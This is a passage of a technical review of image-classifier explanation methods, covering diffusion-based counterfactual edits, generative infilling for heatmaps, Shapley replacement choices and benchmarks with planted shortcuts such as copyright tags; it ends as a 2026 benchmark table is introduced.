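Here μ(x_t) is the mean the diffusion model predicts for the next, less noisy image, and Σ(x_t) is its variance. Most classifiers were trained on clean photographs, so their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable.

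*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced *DiME*, which fully denoises the noisy image x_t at each step before applying the classifier. It computes the classification loss on the clean image, plus a penalty for looking different from the original photograph. It then divides the gradient by √ᾱ_t, the weight of the clean photograph in the noisy mixture, and uses the result to shift x_t. It divides by √ᾱ_t because, with the noise fixed, a small change in x_t corresponds to a change in the clean image that is 1/√ᾱ_t times as large.

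This shortcut avoids backpropagating through all the denoising steps, but one edit still takes about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model. On a small set of faces, DiME changed the classifier's decision 97.9% of the time. Applying the classifier directly to the noisy images reduced that rate to 19.7%, and using the original photograph's gradient at every step reduced it to 70.0%.

Augustin and colleagues' method, *DVCE*, is cheaper because it estimates the clean image in a single step. It also rescales the gradients so that the same settings work for different photographs and classifiers. With ordinary classifiers, however, the edits were tiny and looked like adversarial changes. The researchers therefore added a second classifier, trained to be robust. Let v be the gradient of the classifier under study and w the gradient of the robust one. If the angle between them is at most 30°, DVCE follows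 w. Otherwise it projects w onto the cone of directions within 30° of v, which gives the direction

u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖,

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. A small step along u still raises the target probability under the classifier being explained.

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes a weakness of this approach, which is that the edit comes primarily from the robust classifier when the two gradients differ greatly. This may be because v alone produced hardly any visible change, so most of the visible change could come from w⊥ even though its weight is only 0.5, compared with 0.87 for v.

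Augustin and colleagues edited an image of a mosque into a stupa and into a church for each of three ImageNet classifiers. They observed that all three classifiers seemed to treat roofs and towers as the most prominent features. However, the same robust network helped produce all the edits, so it may be partly responsible for the agreement among the classifiers.

*ACE*, the method in which Jeanneret and colleagues compute an attack through a diffusion model, does not need a second classifier. Let F_τ(x′) be the result of adding a little noise to x′ and removing it again. ACE minimises

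L(F_τ(x′), y′) + λd(x′, x)

with 50 steps of a standard attack, and passes the gradient back through every denoising step. Denoising removes fine patterns, so the attack has to find changes that survive it. In one experiment on faces, the noise went up only to step 5 of 50, which preserved the structure of the photograph and kept the computation manageable.

Denoising can also alter details irrelevant to the decision, such as the hairstyle in an edit meant to change a smile. ACE therefore marks the pixels that changed most and restores the original photograph everywhere else, using an infilling method called RePaint to blend the edited and original regions. Because this step selects changes by size rather than by their effect on the classifier, it can keep large, irrelevant changes and remove small, relevant ones.

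### Smoothing, sparsity and diversity

A plausible edit can still exploit a quirk of the classifier. Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's output fluctuates erratically even among plausible images, so the nearest plausible image with a different label may reveal little about what the classifier generally responds to. Their *smooth counterfactual explorer* (SCE) adds three steps to ACE's approach.

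The first step is to train a second network f̂ to imitate the classifier f. The training images include adversarially altered ones and blends of two photographs, and f̂ uses smooth activation functions, so it should follow the broad trends of f with fewer small fluctuations. SCE takes its gradients from f̂ but stops only when f changes its decision. In a test on artificial images of a square on a plain background, 100% of edits succeeded with the smoothing and 2% without it.

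The second step keeps the edit sparse. ACE restores unchanged regions once, at the end, whereas SCE restores them after every gradient step. Bender and colleagues argue that a clear change to one feature is easier to understand than faint changes to many features, even if the faint changes are smaller in total.

However, a sparse edit can leave out features that the classifier relies on. Suppose a logit equals z1 + 0.9 × z2 and has to rise by 1. The change with the smallest sum of absolute values raises z1 by 1 and doesn't change z2, so z2 looks irrelevant. SCE's third step therefore blocks the changes it has already made and searches again. With z1 blocked, the search has to raise z2 by about 1.11. Finally, SCE groups similar edits and ranks the groups. On a classifier for blond hair, it found some edits that darkened the hair and others that altered features associated with sex, for example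 by adding a beard.

SCE did better than DiME and ACE in most of the researchers' tests, but if f relies on a fine pattern that f̂ fails to imitate, the smoothing makes the search unlikely to find it. The researchers' test for adversarial edits has a similar bias. It checks whether an edit also changes the decision of another imitation of f, trained from different starting weights, so an edit that relies on a real peculiarity of f can fail.

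### Editing without gradients, and the methods of 2026

Computing gradients requires access to a classifier's weights. *TIME*, which uses a text-to-image model, and *DiffEx*, another diffusion method, do not use gradients. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes text-driven methods as adjusting the vectors that represent a prompt inside the generator. These vectors can be learned from example images, but if the examples are pictures that the classifier sorted into two classes, the vectors will capture everything that tends to differ between the classes. For the tagged portraits, that includes smiles even if the classifier uses only the tag.

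Four methods from 2026 change different parts of the process:

- *FiRe*, by Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in the paper of the same name, refines one noisy image repeatedly at a fixed noise level and predicts the clean image in a single step. It stops when the target class reaches a set probability, and runs about three times as fast as the strongest recent alternative.
- *CLEAR*, from the same group (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), works on compressed images. When the classifier's gradient points against the direction in which the generator is moving, CLEAR weakens the opposing part and keeps the rest.
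- *C-VCE*, Oueslati and colleagues' method, builds named attributes such as "smiling" and "young" into the diffusion model. The user switches an attribute on or off, and a classifier's gradient determines which regions may change.
- *CounterFlow*, by Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in the paper of the same name, learns to turn images of one class directly into images of another. It trains on pairs of similar photographs that the classifier labelled differently, with an added loss for failing to reach the target class.

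A gradient that opposes the generator may be adversarial noise, or it may point to an unnatural pattern that the classifier relies on. CLEAR's correction cannot distinguish the two. In tests, it kept 83% to 89% of the opposing part of the gradient, so it weakened such patterns without removing them.

### How edits differ from conditional generation

The table compares two ways of using a generator to make a classifier's behaviour visible, which are suited to different questions. One conditions the generator on a representation, and the other uses gradients to steer an edit.

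| | Generator conditioned on a representation | Gradient-steered edit |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the classifier during generation | Usually once, to encode the photograph | Repeatedly, to compute gradients |
| What the images explain | Which images share a representation | Why one photograph gets its label |
| What stays fixed | The representation, if the generator follows it | Whatever the starting noise, distance penalty and mask preserve |
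| What it can miss | Whether the decision uses the retained information | Information the decision ignores, and other features that could also flip it |

A layer may encode both the tag and the smile even if the decision uses only the tag. Samples conditioned on that layer can then show both, whereas an ideal edit would change only the tag.

Some editing methods are conditional generators. Progressive exaggeration conditions on a photograph and a requested output, StylEx on a photograph's code and the classifier's output, CounterFlow on a photograph and a pair of classes, and C-VCE on named attributes. None of them conditions on the classifier's hidden layers, so they don't show what those layers retain. Like other generators conditioned on an output, they can also change correlated features. DiDAE falls between the two approaches, since it edits an encoder's representation, decodes it, and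 then runs the classifier.

### A realistic edit can show an irrelevant feature

The two-attribute case shows how the choice of distance affects an edit. The logit is z1, which has a correlation of 0.8 with z2. Take a portrait with z1 = −0.5 and z2 = −0.4, which the classifier labels "not smiling". To change the label, we raise the logit by 1, to 0.5.

The edit is (δ1, δ2), where δ1 must equal 1. Its ordinary squared distance, δ1² + δ2², is smallest when δ2 = 0, so the smallest edit by this measure changes z1 and leaves z2 alone, as it should.

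A distance can also take into account how the attributes vary together in the data. The usual way is to weight the edit by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives

(δ1² − 1.6 × δ1 × δ2 + δ2²) / 0.36.

With δ1 = 1, the derivative with respect to δ2 is zero when 2 × δ2 = 1.6, so δ2 = 0.8. The smallest edit is now (1, 0.8), with a squared distance of 1. Changing z1 alone has a squared distance of about 2.78, because it moves against the correlation in the data.

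If z1 is the boldness of the tag and z2 is the breadth of the smile, the more realistic edit broadens the smile, even though the classifier ignores it. For a different classifier whose logit is z2, the smallest edit under the same distance is (0.8, 1). Both edits make the tag bolder and the smile broader, so a viewer could hardly tell which classifier relies on which feature.

Diffusion methods don't compute this distance, but they face a similar trade-off between making the finished image plausible and keeping it close to the original. To represent this, suppose both attributes are normally distributed, fix z1 at 0.5, and choose z2 to minimise

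−log p(z1, z2) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the original).

The solution is z2 = (0.4 − 0.144λ) / (1 + 0.36λ). When λ is zero, z2 rises from −0.4 to 0.4. At λ ≈ 2.78 it rises only to 0, and as λ grows further, the solution approaches the starting value of −0.4. How much the smile changes therefore depends on λ, which the researcher chooses, even though the classifier stays the same.

Oueslati and colleagues observed something similar in real images when they tried to add beards to women in CelebA, where bearded women are very rare. A version of DVCE that works on compressed images drew the beards, with visible artefacts, and changed the classifier's decision 74.8% of the time. C-VCE mostly left the faces as they were and changed the decision only 1.3% of the time. When the researchers used C-VCE to switch a face to "male", it also removed makeup, because being male and wearing no makeup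 go together in the data.

They present this behaviour as respecting the correlations in the dataset. That may be desirable in an image editor, but it is a drawback when testing what a classifier relies on. An image of a bearded woman is a good test of whether a beard classifier uses the beard or other features more common in men.

### What the usual scores measure

Researchers compare editing methods mainly on four scores. The *flip rate* is the share of edited images on which the classifier changes its decision. FID measures realism. Closeness scores compare each edited image with its original, either pixel by pixel or, for faces, with a face-recognition network. Sparsity scores measure how few attributes changed, often using a separate network to detect them.

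A high flip rate shows that a method reaches its target, but not that the classifier guided the change. When the DiME researchers added noise to images of faces and removed it without any guidance from the classifier, 8.6% of the decisions still flipped. CounterFlow reached the target class for 68.9% of images even when Sevellec and colleagues trained it without the classification loss. The classifier's labels still determined the training pairs, but they nearly matched the true labels because the classifier was 94.8% accurate. Learning what the classes look like was evidently enough to produce most of the flips.

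CounterFlow also produces intermediate images. In most examples, the classifier's decision flipped early, and later changes made the image a more convincing member of the new class. Much of the visible change was therefore not needed to flip the decision.

FID has a different problem. An edit leaves most pixels untouched, so a method that returned every photograph unchanged would get a nearly perfect score. The ACE researchers therefore split the photographs into two sets, edited one and compared the edited pictures with the other set. This removes the advantage of copying, but typical pictures still score better. If a classifier relies on an unnatural pattern, an edit that shows it clearly may get a worse FID than one that hides it.

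In their DiME study, Jeanneret and colleagues criticised the practice of counting changed attributes. If a classifier relies on several correlated attributes, a good explanation may have to change them all, and the count penalises it for doing so. They proposed a score called correlation difference. For the target attribute q and every other attribute a, it compares their correlation c_{q,a} in the dataset with the correlation c′_{q,a} between the changes that the edits make to them:

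CD = Σ_a |c_{q,a} − c′_{q,a}|.

DiME changed an average of 3.72 attributes, compared with 4.63 for an older method, but their correlation differences were almost equal, at 2.30 and 2.33. Lower scores are better on both measures.

This score can also be better for the wrong edit. If the tag and the smile have a correlation of 0.8 in the dataset, edits that change only the tag produce a correlation of 0, which is 0.8 away from the dataset's. Edits that also broaden the smile in proportion to the change in the tag produce a correlation of 1, which is only 0.2 away, so they score better even though the classifier ignores smiles.

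Zeng and colleagues compiled results for editing smiles in higher-resolution celebrity faces. The table gives the results for four of the methods. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | Attributes changed | Correlation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 2.63 | 1.82 |
| ACE, with a penalty on absolute pixel changes | 95.0% | 3.21 | 1.56 | 2.61 |
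| TIME | 97.1% | 10.98 | 2.97 | 2.32 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.18 | 1.30 | 2.28 |

DiME has the worst FID and the best correlation difference, so the ranking of methods depends on which score is used. None of the columns compares the edited features with those the classifier relies on. In the two-attribute case, the edits (1, 0) and (1, 0.8) both have a flip rate of 100%. The first edit, which is correct, scores better on closeness and sparsity, but the second scores better on realism.

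Scores can also barely change when the classifier changes. Sevellec and colleagues applied CounterFlow to their classifier without the classifier's usual input rescaling, which lowered its accuracy to 86.3%. All the edits still reached the target class, and FID against that class rose from 62.54 to 64.03. They took this as a sign that the method does not require an accurate classifier. The scores do not show whether the images reflected any difference between the two versions of the classifier.

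### Finding which change caused the flip

When a classifier gives one decision for the original photograph and another for the edited one, some difference between the two images must have caused the change. Sorted photographs and linear probes cannot establish this kind of causal fact about the classifier. But this result only shows that the edit as a whole changed the decision, and a viewer usually wants to know which part of the edit mattered.

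When an edit changes both the tag and the smile, one can make each change separately. For the portrait in the two-attribute case, the logits are:

| | Original smile | Broader smile |
|---|---|---|
| Original tag | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bolder tag | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tag accounts for the whole effect. Testing all four versions is important because changing one thing at a time can miss the reliance. As with masking, removing one change at a time misses it when either change is enough to flip the decision, while adding one at a time misses it when both are necessary. StylEx automates part of this test by changing one coordinate at a time, but it tests combinations only when it looks for several coordinates that jointly flip a decision.

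An edit may contain a faint adversarial pattern alongside the visible change. Bender and colleagues report that ACE, despite its diffusion filter, often changed decisions with images that were hard to distinguish from the originals. To check for such a pattern, one can redraw the same visible change without the classifier's gradients, for example by hand or with an unguided generator. If the decision no longer flips, the visible change was probably not the cause. Passing the unedited photograph through the same noising and denoising steps shows how much the generator alone alters the logit.

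It also helps to repeat the test on many photographs and report the change in the logit as well as the flip rate. A portrait with a logit of −0.05 can flip after a trivial change, while one with a logit of −5 may not flip even when the classifier relies heavily on the edited feature.

The hardest part is producing the separate versions. Separating a tag from a smile requires bold tags on straight faces and faint tags on broad smiles. These combinations are rare in the training data, so a generator with a strong prior is likely to draw them badly or hardly at all, as C-VCE did with the beards.

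## Filling in hidden parts of an image with a generator

Infilling works like plain masking, except that a generator fills the hidden region with plausible content, so the classifier never receives an image with a grey rectangle.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, write the classifier's probability for class c without region r as an average over possible fills:

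p(c | x_rest) = E[p(c | x_rest, x_r)].

x_rest is the visible part of the photograph, and a generator samples each fill x_r for the hidden region to match it. If the classifier's probability, averaged over these fills, is well below its probability for the original photograph, the region mattered to the classifier.

### Searching for the region

The number of possible regions doubles with every pixel, so nobody can test them all. Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, searches with gradients instead. It gives each pixel a probability θ of staying visible and draws random masks from these probabilities. In a mask z, visible pixels have the value 1 and hidden ones 0. The generator supplies a fill x̂, and the classifier receives

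z × x + (1 − z) × x̂,

computed pixel by pixel. The score s is the log-odds of the class, log p − log(1 − p). The search can have either of two objectives:

- *Deletion* minimises s + λ × (number of hidden pixels). It looks for the smallest region whose replacement destroys the classification.
- *Preservation* minimises −s + λ × (number of visible pixels). It looks for the smallest region that keeps the classification when the generator redraws everything else.

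A smooth approximation to the random draw makes it possible to adjust θ using gradients. After 300 steps, which take about a minute on one graphics processor, the values of θ form a heatmap.

Deletion produced more stray specks in the heatmaps than preservation did. Chang and colleagues suspect that deletion is too easy, because a fill can lower the class's score by raising the score of any of the other 999 ImageNet classes, as adversarial attacks can. They used preservation for their main experiments.

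Researchers tried six kinds of fill on a ResNet, from the average colour of the training images to CA-GAN, a GAN trained to complete photographs. To score a heatmap, they cropped the photograph to the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarged the crop and classified it. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the image (with shares below 5% counted as 5%) minus the logarithm of the class probability. Lower scores are better, and a small crop that the classifier still recognises gets a low score. Over 50,000 photographs, CA-GAN scored −0.021, compared with 0.766 for blur and 0.836 for the average colour. Boxes that people had drawn around the objects scored 0.392.

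Of the six, CA-GAN produced heatmaps whose boxes least often matched the ones people had drawn. They missed 57.0% of the time, compared with 51.6% for blur and 46.9% for a fixed box in the centre of every image. Chang and colleagues did not expect a close match, because a classifier may need only part of an object or may use its surroundings. For example, their heatmap for a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, included the net around the fish.

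Such findings from preservation are uncertain because a region may be in the heatmap either because the classifier uses it or because the generator can rebuild something useful from it. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) gave an infilling model photographs with everything hidden except a bird. The model drew backgrounds containing feathers and beaks copied from the bird.

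### What changes when a generator replaces grey and blur

Agarwal and Nguyen used deletion, in which the generator mostly has to continue the background over the object. This is closer to what their infilling model, DeepFill-v1, had learned to do. They first hid the bird in 1,000 photographs and checked how often a classifier still named it correctly. The classifier was right for 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% of those with the bird blurred, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with infilling and 4.4% with random noise. Blur and grey leave a recognisable outline. Noise lowered accuracy more than infilling did, but it also produces pictures unlike any the classifier was trained on, so low accuracy alone does not make a fill a good choice.

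Grey patches also change the classifier's output by themselves, sometimes by a lot. In one photograph of a freight car, a grey patch over part of the car lowered the class probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out scattered pieces of the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. Comparing the two would suggest that the background mattered more than the car. The classifier labelled about a fifth of the photographs with scattered grey pieces "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. When Agarwal and Nguyen slid a single patch across photographs, grey patches entirely outside the object changed the probability by 0.09 on average, and infilled patches changed it by 0.04.

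They then put the generator into three existing heatmap methods. The first slides a patch across the image. The second, LIME, hides random sets of irregular pieces and fits a simple model to the results. The third, a simplified version of Meaningful Perturbation, searches for a small region to blur. In the table, lower is better for both localisation error and the deletion score. Localisation error is the share of photographs on which the heatmap's box missed the object. The deletion score is the average class probability as pixels are blanked out in the heatmap's order of importance.

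| Method | Localisation error, original fill | Localisation error, infilling | Deletion score, original fill | Deletion score, infilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Simplified Meaningful Perturbation | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

Infilling helped every time, but only slightly, and neither score quite measures whether a heatmap shows what the classifier relies on. Heatmaps get a higher localisation score when they cover the object, so a correct heatmap of a classifier that relies on a copyright tag would score badly. Computing the deletion score requires blanking out pixels, which creates the same unnatural pictures that infilling is meant to avoid.

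Filling the blanks with generated content makes it hard to separate the effect of the infilling model from that of the classifier. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes a test that hides the most highlighted patches and has Stable Diffusion fill them with the classifier's second choice of class. The test never hides more than half the image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often adds a second object. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) gives an example in which one heatmap method picked pixels at random and another picked them in a structured way. A diffusion model rebuilt the same content in both cases, so their deletion scores were identical. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which measures how much vision-language models depend on the picture, leaves infilling out of its comparison of removal methods because of this difficulty.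 Its own method blocks the model's attention to the hidden patches, which works only in networks built on attention.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers had already argued about whether a replacement should follow the visible content, mostly over tables of numbers and in terms of *Shapley values*. A Shapley value divides a model's output among its input features. One reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order:

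φ_i = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

S is the set of features revealed before feature i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known. Researchers disagree about how to fill in the unknown features. *Conditional* replacement draws them from cases that match the known features, as an ideal infilling model would. *Independent* replacement draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features.

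Take a portrait with z1 = 2 and z2 = 1 in the two-attribute case, where the logit is z1, the correlation is 0.8 and both attributes are normally distributed. The expected logits are:

| Known attributes | Conditional | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| z1 only | 2 | 2 |
| z2 only | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

With conditional replacement, revealing z2 adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. Revealing z1 adds 2 if it comes first and 1.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.6. z2 therefore gets a fifth of the credit, even though the classifier ignores it. With independent replacement, z2 gets 0 and z1 gets 2.

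The error can be much larger. Suppose a second classifier's logit is z2, so its output for the same portrait is 1. Conditional replacement gives 0.8 to z1, which this classifier ignores, and only 0.2 to z2. Given that z1 is 2, the expected value of z2 is 1.6, so learning that z2 is actually 1 lowers the expected output, and this drop counts against z2. Someone who ranked the attributes by these values would conclude that both classifiers rely mainly on z1.

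Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an even simpler case, with two binary features that are always equal and a model that outputs the first. Conditional replacement splits the credit evenly between them, although the model uses only the first. Janzing and colleagues argue that this confuses the properties of a real object, which may go together, with the program's inputs, which can be set separately. They want to explain how the program uses those inputs. Setting one input and leaving the others to vary as usual is an intervention, and independent replacement computes its effect.

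Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that independent replacement creates impossible inputs. Combining some pixels of a handwritten digit with pixels from other digits produces an image that is not a digit, and training did not determine how a network should respond to it. They tested this on artificial data for which they knew the right explanation. Each case had 20 features that normally agreed, but in the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five contradicted the rest. A detector found every outlier. Explanations with independent replacement failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases when the features had very little noise, and in two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. Independent replacement did worse because it mixed values from different cases, which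 created new outliers that the detector responded to.

Frye and colleagues' other main argument is that independent replacement can hide a model's bias, such as its dependence on sex. They trained a network to predict income, then adjusted it to stop depending on the person's recorded sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of people, yet the independent Shapley value for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional values barely changed. Janzing and colleagues' reasoning suggests a different description of this result, that the adjusted network no longer uses the entry for sex but gets the same information from other entries. Both descriptions are accurate, and someone checking for discrimination needs to know both.

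Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between independent and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their average. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent replacement, because conditional replacement had spread credit to features whose values made no difference to the prediction. In a search for genes that affect a drug response, conditional replacement found more of the 40 genes that mattered among 1,000. The model used only a few genes from each correlated group, but the researchers wanted to learn about the biology, not about which genes the model used. Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most explanations of AI systems.

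Attributes such as the tag and the smile should vary independently, because the question is what the model relies on. The objection about impossible inputs applies mainly to varying pixels independently. A face assembled from the pixels of twenty others is impossible, but a portrait with a bold tag and a straight face is only unusual. The ideal fill would therefore look like part of a photograph, but its content would not be predicted from the rest of the picture. Ordinary infilling models meet only the first condition, because they learn to predict the hidden part.

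How much harm this does depends on the objective. With deletion, hiding z2 in the example with an ideal infilling model leaves the logit at 2, so the ignored attribute correctly gets no credit. Hiding z1 lowers the logit by only 1.2 on average, because the fill partly restores z1 from z2. Deletion can understate the classifier's reliance on a region, but it cannot credit a region that the classifier ignores. With preservation, an ignored region can get credit. If only z2 stays visible, the logit still averages 0.8, so z2 appears to support the decision.

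### A generator that shares the classifier's bias

When two features nearly always occur together and one is hidden, a generator can restore it almost completely. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, warn that this is likely when the generator and the classifier learn from the same photographs. Suppose every ship in the training set is on water, and the classifier recognises ships by the water. If we hide everything but the ship, the generator paints the water back and the classifier answers "ship". The ship then seems to be enough for the decision, although the classifier has learned nothing about ships, so the method misses the cases that matter most.

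Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing, not an experiment, so they do not show how often the problem occurs. But the condition is common. For example, Agarwal and Nguyen paired each classifier with an infilling model trained on the same dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which cutting a cat-shaped region out of a plain black image and surrounding it with random noise makes a cat appear that was never in the picture.

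Wäldchen and colleagues propose a method that avoids modelling the data. A classifier, Arthur, receives only a small part of each image. One network, Merlin, picks parts that lead Arthur to the right class, while another, Morgana, picks parts that lead him to the wrong one. Arthur may decline to answer. If Merlin usually succeeds and Morgana usually fails, the parts that Merlin picks must carry information about the class, and they prove a lower bound on how much. But the classifier has to be trained this way from the start, so the method cannot explain an existing one, and they tested it only on small datasets.

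### Removing a cue by recombining images

When a dataset's images are stored as separate layers, researchers can remove a cue without using a generator to fill the gap. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) removed cues this way to trace how a cue's influence moves through a network. They ran a classifier on each image with and without the cue, and kept the pairs in which removing the cue lowered the logit of the predicted class by at least 0.5.

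For waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds, they kept the bird's pixels and replaced a water background with a land one, or the reverse. They also swapped backgrounds in UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of cars. Each UrbanCars picture also contains a second object that usually matches the type of car, and they removed it by restoring the background beneath it. Neither procedure used generative infilling.

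They needed a generator only for a supplementary test on dog pictures that had no separate layers. They cut the dog out of one picture, used the diffusion model BrushNet to erase the dog from another picture with different scenery, and pasted the first dog in. BrushNet's input did not include the first dog, so its fill could not depend on that dog's breed. This comes close to the ideal fill, which has plausible pixels and content independent of the dog being tested.

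Wang and Lu then took the internal representation of the original image at one layer, replaced only the positions where the cue had been with those from the second run, and let the network finish. At layer l, they computed

W_l = (original logit − logit after replacement) / (original logit − logit without the cue).

W_l is 1 if the replacement undoes the cue's whole effect and 0 if it undoes none of it. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and network, W_l fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three consecutive layers. The median starting point of this low stretch was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other positions, so a late layer's response where the tag was printed may be a poor guide to how much the tag matters.

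The paper's subtitle, which states that classifiers keep using cues after they are removed, refers to removal inside the network. Removing the cue from the picture did change the output, because Wang and Lu selected pairs in which it did. The percentages do not show how often classifiers rely on such cues in the first place.

Replacing water with land removes the water but also adds evidence for the other class. To test whether the choice of replacement mattered, Wang and Lu repeated the analysis with backgrounds sampled without regard to the label. Across 2,312 pairs, the depths at which W_l stayed low in the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.79 and a median difference of 11% of the network's depth. The pattern did not appear when they replaced a background with another of the same kind or when they replaced random positions. Enlarging the replaced area moved the starting point to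 later layers but did not eliminate it.

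## Experiments where the shortcut is known in advance

The most direct way to test an explanation method is to run it on a classifier whose shortcut the experimenter already knows. Researchers usually plant the shortcut themselves by altering or selecting the training images so that an irrelevant feature predicts the label. They then train a classifier on those images and check whether the explanation method shows the planted feature.

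### Confirming that the shortcut took hold

To check that the classifier relies on the planted shortcut, researchers first test it on images that break the correlation. Delzer and Bender did this for the CelebA portraits with a watermark. In one version of their training data, 98% of smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of non-smiling faces had a faint one. The classifier labelled 94.0% of the validation images correctly, because they had the same correlation. When all four combinations of smile and watermark were equally common, its accuracy fell to 51.3%, with 7.3% on the worst combination, so it was evidently relying on the watermark.

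The result was less extreme when the label was blond hair and the shortcut was the person's sex. Accuracy averaged 72.7% over the four combinations of hair color and sex and was 38.2% in the worst, so the classifier used both the shortcut and the hair. For a classifier like this, an explanation that shows only the shortcut is incomplete.

### Scoring edits against a planted shortcut

In the 2025 study that introduced SCE, the counterfactual method that takes its gradients from a smoothed imitation of the classifier, Bender and colleagues also built a benchmark. Three of its datasets have a planted shortcut:

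- *Square* consists of artificial images of a small square on a plain background. The label depends on the brightness of the square, but the brightness of the background is correlated with it in training. The background covers many more pixels, and the classifier learns to use it.
- *CelebA with a copyright tag* uses a tag in the bottom right corner that is correlated with smiling.
- *Camelyon17* consists of microscope images of tissue, some of it cancerous. In training, all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, so the classifier can go by differences in colour between the hospitals.

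Besides the flip rate, the benchmark uses three scores that matter here. The *non-adversarial rate* is

NA = (flips that also occur in a second network) / (all flips),

where the second network is a separately trained imitation of the classifier. A low rate suggests that the edits exploit quirks of one particular set of weights.

The *dominant rate* requires knowing which two features compete, such as the background and the square:

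DR = R_actual / R_true.

The dominant rate is R_actual divided by R_true. R_true is how often the classifier follows the dominant feature when the two features conflict, and R_actual is how often the edits change the dominant feature. If the classifier follows the background in 90% of conflicts and 72% of the edits change the background, the dominant rate is 80%. The rate exceeds 100% if the edits change the dominant feature more often than the classifier follows it.

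The *gain* measures whether the edits help to repair the classifier. A teacher, in these experiments another network without the bias, looks at every edit that flipped the decision. If the teacher thinks that the true class has not changed, the edit joins the training data with its original label. A straight face with a bolder tag, for example, becomes a new example of "not smiling". After retraining,

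gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (error rate before),

measured on test images without the planted correlation. Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% halves the errors, which is a gain of 50%. A negative gain means that the repair made the classifier worse.

The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 classifier. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME.

| Dataset | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain |
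|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Square | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Square | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 7.4% | −3.3% |
| Square | SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |
| CelebA with tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| CelebA with tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| CelebA with tag | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 86.6% | 8.3% |
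| CelebA with tag | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Camelyon17 | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| Camelyon17 | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 2.1% | −3.8% |
| Camelyon17 | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 16.3% |
| Camelyon17 | SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 64.8% | 22.0% |

On Square, DiME flipped almost a third of the decisions, but none of its edits registered as a change to the background, which the classifier mainly used. On Camelyon17, it flipped 93.0% of the decisions, but retraining on its edits made the classifier slightly worse. SCE flipped the fewest decisions on Camelyon17 and had the highest gain from retraining.

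All four methods used the same design of diffusion model, so the generator alone can't explain why the dominant rate ranged from 0% to 103.9%. How each method uses the classifier must matter a great deal. The generator matters too. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from SCE on Square, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4% and the gain from 93.4% to 32.8%. When they instead removed the step that keeps edits sparse, SCE still flipped every decision, and 93.6% of the flips transferred to the second network. But the dominant rate fell to 25.8%, so flips can transfer well even when most of the edits miss the main feature.

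The same researchers designed SCE and the scores on which it does best. The non-adversarial rate seems especially favourable to SCE, which takes its gradients from one imitation of the classifier, because the test checks the edits on another imitation. The gain is harder to tailor to a method because its last step is counting errors on held-out images. SCE also had the highest gain with a vision transformer on the tagged portraits, though only 30.9%, compared with 16.0% for ACE and −0.4% for DiME.

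### The 2026 benchmark

In 2026, Bender and colleagues used a revised set of scores to evaluate DiDAE, which edits an encoder's representation along one direction and decodes the result. One new score is the share of all photographs for which a method produced a flip that also transferred to a second network. This stops a method from scoring well on a few easy cases, as ACE did on Square in 2025. Another replaces the dominant rate r with exp(−|ln r|), which penalizes overshooting as much as undershooting, so rates of 0.8 and 1.25 both score 0.8.

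The table shows the share of transferable flips and the gain on three datasets. In CelebA-Blond, the label is hair colour and the shortcut is sex. DAE is an older type of diffusion autoencoder that makes one combined edit for each classifier.

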